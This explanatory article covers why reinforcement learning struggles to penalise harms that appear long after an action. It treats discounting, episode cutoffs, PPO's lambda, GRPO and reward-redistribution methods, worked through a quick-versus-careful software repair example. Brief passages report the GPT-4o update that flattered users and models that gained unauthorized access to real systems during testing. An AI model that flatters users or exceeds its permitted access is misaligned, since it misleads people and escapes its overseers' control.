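# Credit assignment for harms that appear long after an agent acts

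## What is the problem of delayed harm?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, a scoring system gives it a numerical score for how well it did, and the training procedure adjusts the program to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Developers have used reinforcement learning to teach programs to play games and control robots, and more recently to help train the language models behind products such as ChatGPT.

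Delayed harm is damage that appears many steps, or whole training runs, after the action that caused it. For example, a software patch might work today but bring down a server in three months. In reinforcement learning, such damage can affect what the program learns only through the score. Someone has to count the harm, it has to appear before the score is final, and the training procedure has to connect it to the action that caused it. If any of these conditions fails, the harm has no effect on training, which may even strengthen the behaviour responsible.

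### The basic terms

The agent is the program being trained, and its environment is whatever it acts on. A step is one action by the agent and the environment's response. The agent chooses its actions by a rule called the policy, which training changes. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a thermostat. The thermostat reads the room temperature, switches the heater on or off, and receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. Its policy starts out more or less random, so the temperature swings wildly. An episode is one run of the task in training, from start to end. Over many episodes, the thermostat learns to heat the room when it is cold.

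Judging an action only by the reward at the same step would miss everything the action leads to. The quantity that matters is therefore the return, the sum of rewards from a given step onward:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight for each step of delay. With γ = 1, late rewards count in full.

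The value of a situation is the average return the agent can expect if it follows its policy from there. An action has an expected return of its own, and subtracting the situation's value from it gives the advantage: how much better the action should do than the policy's average action in the same situation. In the most common family of algorithms for language models, policy gradient methods, the advantage drives the learning. For each recorded action, the algorithm works out which small change to the policy's parameters would make that action more likely, and multiplies the change by the advantage:

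Δθ ∝ A(s, a) ∇ log π(a | s)

The policy's parameters are θ, and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in situation s. A positive advantage makes the action more likely next time, and a negative one makes it less likely. If a harm is never included in the estimate of the advantage, it cannot make the action that caused it less likely.

### Where a language model's rewards come from

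The thermostat's reward comes from a thermometer, but no instrument measures the quality of an essay. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people therefore compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to score new answers as those people would. The policy update then makes the language model produce high-scoring kinds of answer more often. AI models can also supply the comparisons. Where a task has a checkable result, developers often replace the reward model with a program that compares the final answer with the known solution or runs the model's code against unit tests, which are small automatic checks that the code gives the right output. In the simplest version Lambert describes, code earns 1 if it passes every test and 0 if it fails any. Whether the score comes from a reward model or a program, it usually covers the response as a whole. Unit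 tests measure only what the code does when the tests run, which may differ greatly from what it does later under real traffic.

Language models that act as agents, browsing the web or editing code, go through much longer episodes than a chatbot answering one question. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) puts these episodes at 10 to more than 100 turns, usually with one reward at the end. In one reported setup for SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real software faults, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per task. Several popular algorithms give every token in an episode the same advantage, the value that determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it. If a wrong tool call at turn 3 makes the task fail, the dozens of correct actions after it therefore get the same penalty as the mistake.

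### A quick repair and a careful one

Suppose a software agent has to repair a fault in a running service. It can patch the symptom quickly or find and fix the underlying defect. The patch immediately earns 1 point more than the full fix, but it makes an outage about 500 steps later much more likely. An outage loses the agent 10 points.

| Repair | Points now | Probability of outage | Expected cost of outage | Expected total |
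|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 1 | 0.18 | 1.8 | −0.8 |
| Careful | 0 | 0.02 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

The careful repair is better by 0.6 points, but only because of the outage. If an agent's policy picks each repair half the time, the value of its situation is −0.5, halfway between the two totals. The quick repair then has an advantage of −0.3 and the careful one +0.3, so training moves the policy towards careful repairs. If the outage is missing from the record, the totals become 1 and 0, the value becomes 0.5, and the quick repair has an advantage of +0.5. Training now favours the worse repair, and more strongly than it favoured the better one before. The preference flips whenever training counts less than 62.5% of the outage's penalty.

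The numbers are illustrative, but it is not unusual for a repair to cause harm later. Woodruff (2026), in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, describes a case from Microsoft's initial report on an outage in November 2026. In July, the company had shipped a fix to the gateway servers in front of Microsoft 365. The fix contained a bug that made the servers lock up under a certain type of load, and it was in production worldwide for more than three months before the outage. Microsoft said AI agents were not involved, so the case illustrates the delay but is not evidence of how agents behave. Also in November, Forlini (2026), in *A failure of implementation*, reported that some patches for security flaws uncovered by AI were themselves causing system failures.

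### Four ways to lose the outage

Training can give the outage too little weight. A discount factor below 1 shrinks every late penalty, and over 500 steps even one only slightly below 1 can reduce the outage's weight to less than the required 62.5%.

The record can also include the outage at full weight without showing any connection to the repair. Between the repair and the outage, the agent does 500 steps of other work. The return of every one of those actions includes the same 10-point penalty as the repair's, so the total doesn't distinguish the bad patch from the harmless documentation the agent wrote an hour before the servers went down.

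An outage can also come too late to affect the agent's score. The patch passes its tests, a reviewer approves it, the score goes into the training data, and the service fails the following month. Better credit assignment within the episode cannot help, because the episode's record does not include the outage.

Sometimes everybody knows about an outage but nobody traces it to the agent. Engineers can see that the servers locked up, but they may need a long search to find out which of several hundred recent changes caused it and who or what wrote that change. Such searches can be large. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity tests in connection with its disclosure that some of its models had gained unauthorized access to real systems.

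Fixing one of these failures can leave another in place. Setting the discount factor to 1 does not account for an outage that happens after the score is final. Even if the score stays open for three months, the outage can't be attributed to an agent if nobody knows by then whose patch caused it.

### The credit assignment problem

A record of an outcome may not show what caused it. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, gave the classic statement of this difficulty in 1961, as the credit assignment problem. A chess game ends in a win or a loss, but a vast number of internal decisions lie behind that result, and a learning machine must somehow divide the credit among them. Minsky remarked that giving each of a million decisions a millionth of the credit works only in special cases where the decisions are sufficiently independent of one another.

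As a cautionary example, Minsky described a program by the researcher Friedberg that was designed to learn to write very simple computer programs. It generated 64 instructions at random, ran them, and reinforced individual instructions according to whether the whole program had worked. It learned to solve some extremely simple problems, but took about 1,000 times longer than chance would have. Minsky thought rewarding single instructions was bound to go badly because the credit for a working program belongs to groups of instructions that do a job together. He thought complex problems would need local definitions of success, with the task broken into parts that a learner could get right or wrong separately.

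Six decades later, Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that researchers still agreed on the informal question and differed over the mathematics. Their own definition makes credit assignment the problem of estimating, from a finite amount of experience, how much an action influences an outcome. They write the influence as a function K(c, a, g) of a context c (the situation, for instance), an action a and a goal g. Solving the problem means finding parameters φ for a learned function K̃ such that

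K̃(c, a, g, φ) = K(c, a, g)

for every context, action and goal. The definition deliberately leaves K open. The advantage is one candidate. A measure of causal influence would be more reliable when conditions change, but it is notoriously hard to learn from observed associations, whereas expected returns are easier to learn and more brittle.

Pignatelli and colleagues also distinguish two situations that the literature often conflates. In the first, an action regularly produces an outcome, but only after a long delay. In the second, actions have little influence on the outcome except in a few rare instances. The outage has elements of both, because it comes 500 steps late and more than four out of five quick repairs never lead to one.

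The definition starts from a set of recorded experience, as any such definition must. A perfect solution would distinguish the repair from the 500 steps that followed. It still could not assign credit for an outage that happened after the record ended, or for one that the record never linked to this agent.

### Why a late harm is not just a late success with a minus sign

Much of the research on credit assignment deals with delayed success. In a standard test, the agent must pick up a key that will open a door much later in the episode. Delayed harms are harder to learn from in practice, although in theory only the sign of the reward changes, and a method that can credit picking up the key should also be able to blame an action that causes harm later.

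One difficulty is that delayed harms are often rare. A quick repair scores higher than a careful one in about 82% of one-to-one comparisons, even when both are followed to the end and the outage is counted in full, although the quick repair is worse on average. Successes can also start out rare, but Pignatelli and colleagues point out that once an agent begins to credit the right actions, it succeeds more often, and the extra successes improve its estimates further. The opposite happens with harms, because as the agent gets better at avoiding outages, it has fewer of them to learn from.

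Developers also know what success looks like and build something to detect it, but harms may be of a kind that nobody was looking for. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The usual evaluations generally looked good, and small-scale trials suggested that users liked the model. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but the company had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy, and it released the update. It began rolling the update back three days later. This harm came to light quickly, but one that took longer to appear would have passed the same evaluations and had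 more time to do damage.

Harm can also fall on people who have no say in the reward, whereas a success usually benefits whoever is running the training, and they count it. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Designing Societally Beneficial Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2022) gives the example of a news recommender that learns from clicks and, over time, leads editors to write clickbait. The designers had treated the supply of articles as a fixed part of the environment, so the reward contained no term for what happened to it. The same article argues that the choice of horizon, the timescale over which the agent plans, can itself shift harm onto other people. In the repair example, the people who lose the 10 points might be customers of a customer, and the agent's developers may never read a log that records their lost afternoon.

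## How do discounting and cutoffs make an agent ignore late harm?

With a discount factor γ below 1, a penalty k steps away keeps only γᵏ of its weight in the return. Researchers often summarise a discount factor by its effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), as Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026) do in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*. This is the sum of the weights 1, γ, γ² and so on. With γ = 0.99 the effective horizon is 100 steps, so one point per step forever is worth as much as 100 undiscounted steps of one point each. With γ = 0.999 the horizon is 1,000 steps.

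The effective horizon is not a boundary. A penalty at that distance still has about 37% of its weight, and one at half the distance has already lost about 40%. Whether the agent avoids a harm depends on how the shrunken penalty compares with what the agent gains now. In the repair example, the quick repair gains 1 point immediately and adds 1.6 points of expected outage cost 500 steps later. The careful repair wins only if

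1.6 × γ⁵⁰⁰ > 1

which requires γ to exceed about 0.9991.

| Discount factor | Effective horizon (steps) | Weight of a penalty 500 steps away | Careful repair's lead (points) | Longest delay at which the careful repair wins (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | about 0 | −1.00 | 4 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.7% | −0.99 | 46 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 61% | −0.03 | 469 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 95% | +0.52 | 4,699 |
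| 1 | unlimited | 100% | +0.60 | any |

At γ = 0.999, the agent still picks the quick repair, even though the effective horizon is twice as long as the delay before the outage. At γ = 0.99, it ignores any outage more than 46 steps away.

Raising the penalty for the outage helps little. At γ = 0.99, the penalty would have to rise from 10 points to about 950 before the agent chose the careful repair. Each time the penalty doubles, the outage can be only 69 steps further away and still change the agent's choice.

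Raising the discount factor part of the way can increase harm. Samiei and colleagues illustrate this with a "hazard fork", where one branch gives 10 points immediately and the other gives 0, then 50, then −50 points over three steps. The second branch is worth 50γ − 50γ², which is more than 10 when γ lies between about 0.28 and 0.72. In that range, the agent values the gain enough to choose the second branch because it still discounts the later loss more heavily. It takes the 10 points when γ is lower, because it gives the gain too little weight, or when γ is higher, because the loss cancels too much of the gain. A developer who raises the discount factor slightly and sees more harmful behaviour may therefore need to raise it further.

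### Why designers discount anyway

Developers could avoid discounting late harm by setting γ to 1. But Denis (2019) observed in *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning* that researchers most often choose values around 0.9, usually without giving a reason.

One good reason to discount is that it makes learning more stable. Many algorithms estimate the value of a situation as the next reward plus the discount factor γ times the estimated value of the next situation, and repeat the calculation until the estimates settle. Pignatelli and colleagues note that this update is a contraction, which means each full round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Cutting the error to a tenth takes at most 22 rounds at γ = 0.9 but can take about 2,300 at γ = 0.999, and at γ = 1 the guarantee no longer holds. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization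 in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that, with neural networks, a lower discount factor generally gives much more stable performance than γ = 1, even when the real objective has no discount.

Discounting also reduces variance, which is how much returns differ between episodes by chance. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) lists this among the reasons developers introduce a discount that the task itself does not call for. The undiscounted return of a repair includes the results of 500 steps of other work. A discount removes most of that noise, but it also removes the outage from the return.

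A third reason is that the future is uncertain. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, show that discounting by γ is mathematically equivalent to not discounting but having a probability of 1 − γ of dying at each step and collecting nothing more. An agent with γ = 0.99 behaves as if it had a 1% chance of dying at each step, and so a 0.7% chance of surviving 500 steps. This makes sense for rewards that the agent must be there to collect, but much less sense for an outage, because a bad patch can bring down the servers whether or not the agent is still running.

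The equivalence also assumes that the agent knows the risk exactly. If the risk is uncertain and follows an exponential distribution with mean k, the right weight for a reward t steps away is 1/(1 + kt). This is hyperbolic discounting, which psychologists have observed in people and animals. At long delays, the weight falls more slowly than it does with a fixed γ. With k = 0.01, about the same average risk as γ = 0.99, a penalty 500 steps away keeps a sixth of its weight. The 10-point outage would still be too small to change the agent's choice, but a 38-point outage would be enough, compared with 950 points under exponential discounting.

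### Objectives that give late harm more weight

In 1962 the mathematician David Blackwell proved that every problem with finitely many situations and actions has a threshold above which the exact value of γ doesn't change which policies are optimal. A policy that is optimal for every γ between that threshold and 1 is called Blackwell-optimal, and at least one always exists.

Grand-Clément and Petrik outline the proof. The difference in value between any two policies is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so unless it is zero everywhere, it equals zero at only finitely many points. One policy can overtake the other only at these points. There are also finitely many policies, so there is a last overtaking point, and whichever policy is best after it stays best all the way to 1. That point is γ ≈ 0.9991 for the two repairs and about 0.72 for the hazard fork.

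The theorem doesn't guarantee a practical threshold. In Denis's example, an agent can stay where it is and earn a tiny reward ε at every step, or walk H steps to a place that pays 1 per step. It stays put whenever ε > γᴴ. If ε is 0.01, γ must exceed 0.995 for the agent to make a walk of 1,000 steps, and 0.9995 for one of 10,000. To set γ properly, a developer would have to know how late the consequences can come, which nobody knows for a harm that hasn't been seen yet.

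An agent with the right γ may still choose the wrong policy if its value estimates are slightly off. At γ = 0.9999, the careful repair is worth half a point more, but an agent that can earn a point per step may have values of up to 10,000, so an estimation error of 0.01% could hide the difference. Denis shows more generally that a nearly accurate solution can still select the wrong policy. For similar reasons, *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) recommends a γ above the threshold but not too close to 1, where rounding can prevent an algorithm from distinguishing the best policy from others with the same long-run average reward.

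Another option is to drop the discount and maximise the average reward per step over an unlimited future:

g = lim (1/T) E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T] as T → ∞

Average reward gives every step equal weight, early or late, but rewards and losses confined to a finite period don't change the long-run average. If the agent makes only one repair, neither the point it gains nor the 10 points it may lose affects the average. If it makes a repair every 1,000 steps, the quick method averages −0.0008 points per step and the careful one −0.0002, so the agent prefers the careful one. Average reward therefore works for harm that recurs or never ends, but not for a one-off disaster followed by full recovery.

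Average reward is also harder to optimise. A small change in the policy can cause a sudden jump in the average, and the update that estimates values is no longer a contraction. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes significant recent progress on average-reward algorithms, with many fundamental statistical questions still open.

An agent can also learn with several discount factors at once. Fedus and colleagues built a network with a shared body and a separate output for each discount factor, γ, and combined the outputs to approximate hyperbolic discounting. In a small test world with an uncertain risk of dying, the combination estimated the value of each path with a mean squared error of 0.002, against at least 0.566 for any single discount factor they tried. It also beat a strong standard agent on 14 of 19 Atari games. However, an agent that learned with all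 the discount factors but acted on only one did nearly as well. The benefit on Atari therefore seems to have come from what the network learned by training on several discount factors, so the result is weak evidence that agents of this kind take better account of late consequences.

Samiei and colleagues trained a small network to choose the mix of discount factors for each situation. In simple grid worlds, the agent adapted to three successive tasks with different best horizons, and in the third it always learned to reach a distant jackpot before the jackpot disappeared. But in about half the runs on that task, the network gave more weight to discount factors that did worse when used alone. A mix also cannot give a late penalty more weight than its largest discount factor does, and Fedus and colleagues capped their largest factor to keep learning stable.

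### Safety limits can have the same gap

Some developers take harm out of the reward and set a limit on it instead. An agent may accept even a penalty of 100 points for a collision if it expects to earn more elsewhere, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns, whereas a limit separates what the developer wants from what must not happen. In one of the most popular versions, according to Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the agent maximises reward while keeping an expected discounted cost below a threshold ξ:

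E[Σ γ_cᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ ξ

Here c is the cost of a step and γ_c is a discount factor for costs, also below 1. Suppose an outage has a cost of 1 and the developer sets the threshold at 0.05, hoping to allow outages after at most 5% of repairs. The quick repair causes an outage 18% of the time. With γ_c = 0.99 and a delay of 500 steps, its expected discounted cost is 0.0012, far below the threshold. Even a repair that was certain to cause an outage would meet the limit, with a discounted cost of 0.0066.

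The usual way of setting the threshold does not correct for the discounting of late harm. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) converts a limit on dangerous actions, such as 10% of steps, into a discounted threshold by dividing it by 1 − γ, which gives 10 at γ = 0.99. This assumes that danger is spread evenly over time. Delayed harm is discounted more heavily, so the agent can cause far more of it before reaching the threshold.

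A developer could lower the threshold to allow for the longest delay. Multiplying 0.05 by 0.99⁵⁰⁰ gives a threshold of about 0.0003, which would rule out the quick repair and still allow the careful one. But it would also forbid any action with more than a 0.03% chance of an immediate outage, which might leave the agent able to do very little. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) proves that a discounted limit can safely replace a limit on the probability of harm, but only if γ is high enough and the horizon short enough.

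Limiting the probability directly is cleaner. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extended a training method to cover requirements such as "stay in the safe region for the whole episode with at least a given probability", and used it to train a humanoid robot and a small drone. Under this kind of limit, a collision counts equally at any step of the episode, but does not count after the last step.

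### What changes for language models

Developers of language models often use no discount. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes γ = 1 as common practice in reinforcement learning from human feedback. A penalty then keeps its full weight through the last step of the episode and has none after that, whereas a discount would reduce its weight gradually.

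*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) formalises this arrangement for problems with checkable answers. The model writes until it ends its answer or reaches a length limit H. A program then checks the answer and returns 1 or 0. With γ = 1, the expected return is the probability of a correct answer within H tokens, so nothing that happens afterwards affects it. Even a 100-turn episode for a language-model agent would end well before an outage 500 turns away, so training would favour the quick repair.

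An algorithm can extend its view past a cutoff by bootstrapping, which means adding an estimate V of the value still to come. If the record stops after n steps, the return becomes

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + γⁿV(sₜ₊ₙ)

Suppose training cuts the record after 400 steps, with γ = 1. If V is −1.8 for a service with the quick patch and −0.2 for one with the careful fix, the two repairs are again worth −0.8 and −0.2, and the agent learns the right preference even though the outage comes after the cutoff. But V can reflect the outage only if the outage appears somewhere in training. It appears at the hundredth step of the next stretch if training continues with the same service, but never appears if every episode starts with a fresh one. In Ayoub and colleagues' setting, there is nothing to estimate, because the task ends with the answer and all later rewards are zero by definition.

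Some developers discount language models' rewards to make their responses more concise. Ayoub and colleagues multiplied the reward for a correct answer by γ for each token of reasoning. On a set of school mathematics problems, one model's average response fell from 218 tokens to 170, with accuracy unchanged at 91%. In a further experiment, accuracy also fell when they lowered γ too far. They proved that, with γ close enough to 1, the best policy maximises the chance of a correct answer and, among equally accurate policies, has the shortest successful responses. This is harmless for mathematics problems, but it suggests a risk for software. If two repairs both pass the tests, the discount favours the one that took less reasoning, even if the extra reasoning included checks that would have prevented an outage.

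The effect of a discount factor also depends on whether delay is counted in turns or tokens. In the SWE-bench setup that Zhang reports, an average turn used about 2,000 tokens. A discount factor of 0.999 would leave the next turn's rewards with 99.9% of their weight if applied once per turn, but only about 13% if applied at every token.

### How a final reward can fade even without a discount

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy gradient method, has a second parameter that can weaken late rewards. PPO usually relies on generalized advantage estimation. A value model predicts the return from each point in the episode, and at every step the algorithm measures how far events departed from the prediction:

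δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

It then estimates the advantage by adding up these errors, with less and less weight on later ones:

Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The parameter λ ranges from 0, where the estimate uses only the next step and relies on the value model for the rest, to 1, where it uses everything that happened up to the end of the episode, including all the noise. Yuan and colleagues give 0.95 as the typical setting. With γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, the direct weight of a final reward on a token 100 tokens earlier is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Zhang reports that responses to hard competition problems can run to 10,000 tokens or more. Over such distances, the direct weight is practically zero.

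None of this matters if the value model is accurate. Before the repair, the situation is worth −0.5. The quick repair earns 1 point and leads to a situation worth −1.8, so its first error is 1 − 1.8 + 0.5 = −0.3, which is its true advantage. Later errors average zero because the prediction already includes the risk of an outage. The expected harm therefore counts against the repair immediately, 500 steps before any outage.

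Suppose the value model can't distinguish between the two patches and predicts −1 after either. The quick repair's first error becomes 1 − 1 + 0.5 = +0.5. The correction comes only when the servers fail, and by then, with λ = 0.95, its weight is less than one part in a hundred billion. The agent learns to prefer the quick repair, just as it would if the outage were missing from the record.

λ can also distort the value model, because standard PPO uses it to compute that model's training targets, and the final reward fades from these as well. Yuan and colleagues therefore set λ to 1 for the value model, so that it learned directly from final scores, and kept 0.95 for the policy. Developers often start the value model as a copy of the reward model, which tends to give unfinished answers low scores. This had made early tokens look better than they were and led the policy to write shorter and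 shorter responses, so Yuan and colleagues also trained the value model in advance on complete responses.

On problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, standard PPO solved 5.6% and the version with both changes solved 41.3%. Setting λ = 1 for the policy too lowered the score to 29.4%, which suggests that removing the fade entirely let in too much noise. The value model's poor starting point also contributed to standard PPO's failure, so the improvement doesn't measure the effect of fading alone. The experiment does show that a policy can learn from a distant result when its own λ is below 1, provided that the value model learns from the result in full.

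That condition is hard to meet for delayed harm, because the value model needs enough examples of outages to learn from, and its input must include whatever distinguishes a bad patch from a good one. Zhang points out that an agent's text history may leave out the facts that determine the outcome, and that value models remain proxies unless someone checks them against what happens when the agent continues.

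Many developers now do without a value model. One algorithm that does so, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares several responses to the same prompt and gives every token in a response the same advantage. It solved 35.8% of the problems in Yuan and colleagues' comparison. If an outage falls within the episode, GRPO applies its penalty at full strength to the repair and to everything the agent did afterwards.

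## Why is a late penalty hard to connect to its cause?

Even if the record of an episode includes the outage and the 10-point penalty is not discounted, the agent still has to learn that the penalty came from a repair it made 500 steps earlier. The two basic ways to estimate an action's value are Monte Carlo returns and temporal-difference learning. A long delay makes Monte Carlo returns noisy and temporal-difference learning slow.

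### Noise from everything in between

A Monte Carlo method waits for the episode to end, adds up every reward that came after an action, and averages the totals over many episodes. The average is correct with enough episodes, but each total also includes the results of the agent's other actions. Pignatelli and colleagues point out that as tasks grow more complex, a single action affects a vanishingly small part of the outcome.

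The quick and careful repairs differ by 0.6 points on average. Suppose the totals vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 20 points, almost all of it from the other 500 steps. To detect a difference δ between two averages when the standard deviation is σ, a tester needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

episodes of each kind. The two constants correspond to a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists (5% significance) and an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power). With σ = 20 and δ = 0.6, the tester needs about 17,400 episodes with each repair.

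If the tester ignores the totals and only counts outages, the comparison is between 18% and 2%, and about 50 episodes of each kind of repair are enough to show that quick repairs cause more outages. They aren't enough to show that the penalties for the extra outages outweigh the point a quick repair gains. Settling that from the repair's own points and the outage penalties takes about 365 episodes of each kind, and using full totals takes 48 times as many. A training algorithm has to learn from the same noisy numbers, even though it doesn't run significance tests.

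An episode has to be long enough to include the outage, but lengthening it further makes this worse. If the other work adds equal and independent variation at every step, an episode of 2,000 steps has four times the variance of one with 500. The tester would then need about 70,000 episodes of each repair, and the extra 1,500 steps would contain no information about the patch. Once the episode includes the harm, isolating that harm from the rest of the score matters far more than a longer run.

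Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value*, derived the same effect for policy gradient methods. They studied tasks with three phases: an action with a late effect, an unrelated distraction with rewards of its own, and finally the late reward. The ratio of signal to noise in the policy update Δθ is approximately

‖E[Δθ]‖² / (C × Var[distraction rewards] + Var[Δθ without the distraction])

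where C does not depend on the rewards. When the distraction's rewards vary a lot, the ratio falls in inverse proportion to their variance. Developers can compensate by averaging over more episodes, but ten times the variance then takes about ten times the data. They also usually subtract a predicted return from each total. This removes differences that the agent could know in advance, such as an unusually fragile service, but not the random events that follow the repair.

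### News that travels one step per episode

Temporal-difference learning doesn't wait for the total. After each step, it compares its estimate for the action just taken with the reward received plus its estimate for the next action, and moves the old estimate part of the way:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Q is the estimated return of an action, and the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. Because the update uses an average estimate of the future instead of what happened in one episode, noise from later steps doesn't accumulate. But the first outage changes only the estimate for the step just before it. In the next episode the change can reach the step before that, and so on back towards the repair.

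Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) calculated in *RUDDER* how slowly estimates change when they all start at zero and the only reward comes at the end. The estimate for an action i steps before the reward cannot change until about the ith episode, and its first change is only αⁱ⁺¹ times the reward, where α is the learning rate. With α = 0.1, the repair's estimate first changes after about 500 episodes, by an amount so small that a computer would normally round it to zero.

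Later episodes move the repair's estimate closer to its correct value. It would get halfway there after about 5,000 episodes if the agent went through exactly the same situations every time. Real services vary more than that, and information about the outage can stall at any situation the agent rarely revisits. The proof applies to learners that keep a separate estimate for every situation. A neural network can generalise between similar situations and may learn faster, but it can also assign blame to similar situations unrelated to the outage.

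Many algorithms, including PPO, mix the two approaches. They carry each surprise back over several steps at once, with the fading that λ causes.

### Moving the penalty to the repair

Arjona-Medina and colleagues designed a method, also called RUDDER, that moves rewards to earlier steps before the agent learns from them. A recurrent network, which reads the episode one step at a time and keeps a running memory, predicts the episode's total return at every step. The new reward for a step is the change in the prediction:

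r′ₜ = ĝₜ − ĝₜ₋₁

A final correction covers any remaining error, so the new rewards add up to the old total.

In the repair example, a perfect predictor starts at −0.5. Its prediction falls to −0.8 after the quick repair and rises to −0.2 after the careful one, so the new rewards are −0.3 and +0.3. The agent receives each repair's true advantage immediately, as it would in PPO with an accurate value model. After a quick repair, a later outage lowers the prediction by 8.2 points, while avoiding an outage raises it by 1.8. Weighted by their probabilities, these changes average zero.

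Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that redistribution leaves the best policies unchanged, because every episode keeps its total reward. They also prove that an ideal redistribution makes the expected future reward zero, so the agent can compare actions by their average immediate reward. With a poor redistribution, the agent still has the right goal but learns more slowly.

The prediction is the hard part. The network learns from the same noisy totals as a Monte Carlo method, but its input also includes everything else that happened. If a failed backup explains part of a low score, the network can attribute that part to the backup and estimate the repair's effect with less noise. It can't remove variation that nothing in the record explains.

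One of the tests was a grid with a time bomb. Each step towards the bomb brings a small penalty and each step away brings a small reward, but an agent that reaches the bomb has a 50% chance of receiving 1,000 points when the episode ends. RUDDER learned to go to the bomb faster than every other method tested. In another test, the first action decides whether the agent gets a bonus at the end, and later random events add to or subtract from the same final score. The table shows the average number of episodes each method needed to learn the right first action.

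| Delay (steps) | RUDDER | Monte Carlo | Temporal-difference learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,520 | 10,921 | 66,141 |
| 20 | 3,814 | 22,911 | 171,572 |
| 35 | 3,850 | 50,464 | 383,422 |

When the delay became 3.5 times longer, Monte Carlo took 4.6 times as many episodes and temporal-difference learning took 5.8 times as many. This growth is slower than the exponential speed-up that Arjona-Medina and colleagues describe. RUDDER's own learning time hardly changed, which is the more useful result. But 35 steps is a short delay compared with 500, and in this task the agent's first action is always visible from its situation.

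The researchers added RUDDER to PPO and tested the combination on 52 Atari games. It learned faster on 32 games and finished with higher scores on 29, while PPO alone did better on the rest. In Seaquest, a submarine game, RUDDER gave credit for surfacing to refill oxygen. In Hero, it produced spurious rewards that disturbed learning. The researchers warn that the recurrent network has trouble with very long sequences. On Atari they trained it on chunks of 512 steps, so the repair and its outage would barely fit into one chunk.

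RUDDER can also place the blame too late, a problem the researchers call explaining away. Suppose the server logs fill with warnings an hour before the outage. The warnings predict the outage better than the patch does, so a network that relies on them lowers its prediction only when they appear. The penalty then moves back an hour to the warnings but never reaches the patch.

*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes several related methods. One learns a reward for each step so that the rewards add up to the episode's return. A much simpler one divides the return equally among all steps. Under this simpler method, the quick repair and the 500 steps after it would each get about 0.02 points of blame for an outage, and only an average over many episodes could distinguish the repair from the other steps.

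### Linking two moments through memory

Another approach skips the steps in between. Hung and colleagues built an agent that stores a summary of every moment in an external memory and looks up old entries when it predicts future rewards. Their algorithm, Temporal Value Transport, treats a strong lookup as a sign that the remembered moment matters. It takes the value the agent predicts now and adds part of it to the reward at the remembered moment:

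rₜ ← rₜ + α × w × V

V is the current prediction, w is how strongly the agent attended to the memory of step t, and α here is a discount for the jump. The algorithm skips memories from the last 1/(1 − γ) steps, which ordinary learning can handle.

In one task, the agent had to look for a coloured square in a maze, collect apples for 30 seconds, and then pick the matching square from a line-up. The 30 seconds were 450 steps, and the apple rewards had a standard deviation of about 25 points, so the task is close to the repair example in both delay and noise. Only the agent with Temporal Value Transport learned to look for the square. In a second task, the agent had to pick up a key before collecting apples so that it could open a door afterwards. A standard agent with no discount could learn this when the apple rewards varied little, but it did worse as Hung and colleagues raised the variance.

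Another task had only penalties. A red key led to a final score of −1, a blue key to −10, and no key to −20. The agent learned to pick the red key, so the method can handle losses as well as gains. However, each choice always led to the same penalty, whereas most quick repairs cause no outage at all. The method can also send value to irrelevant memories. On ordinary tasks that didn't need the method, the agent did about as well with it as without it on many and slightly worse on one.

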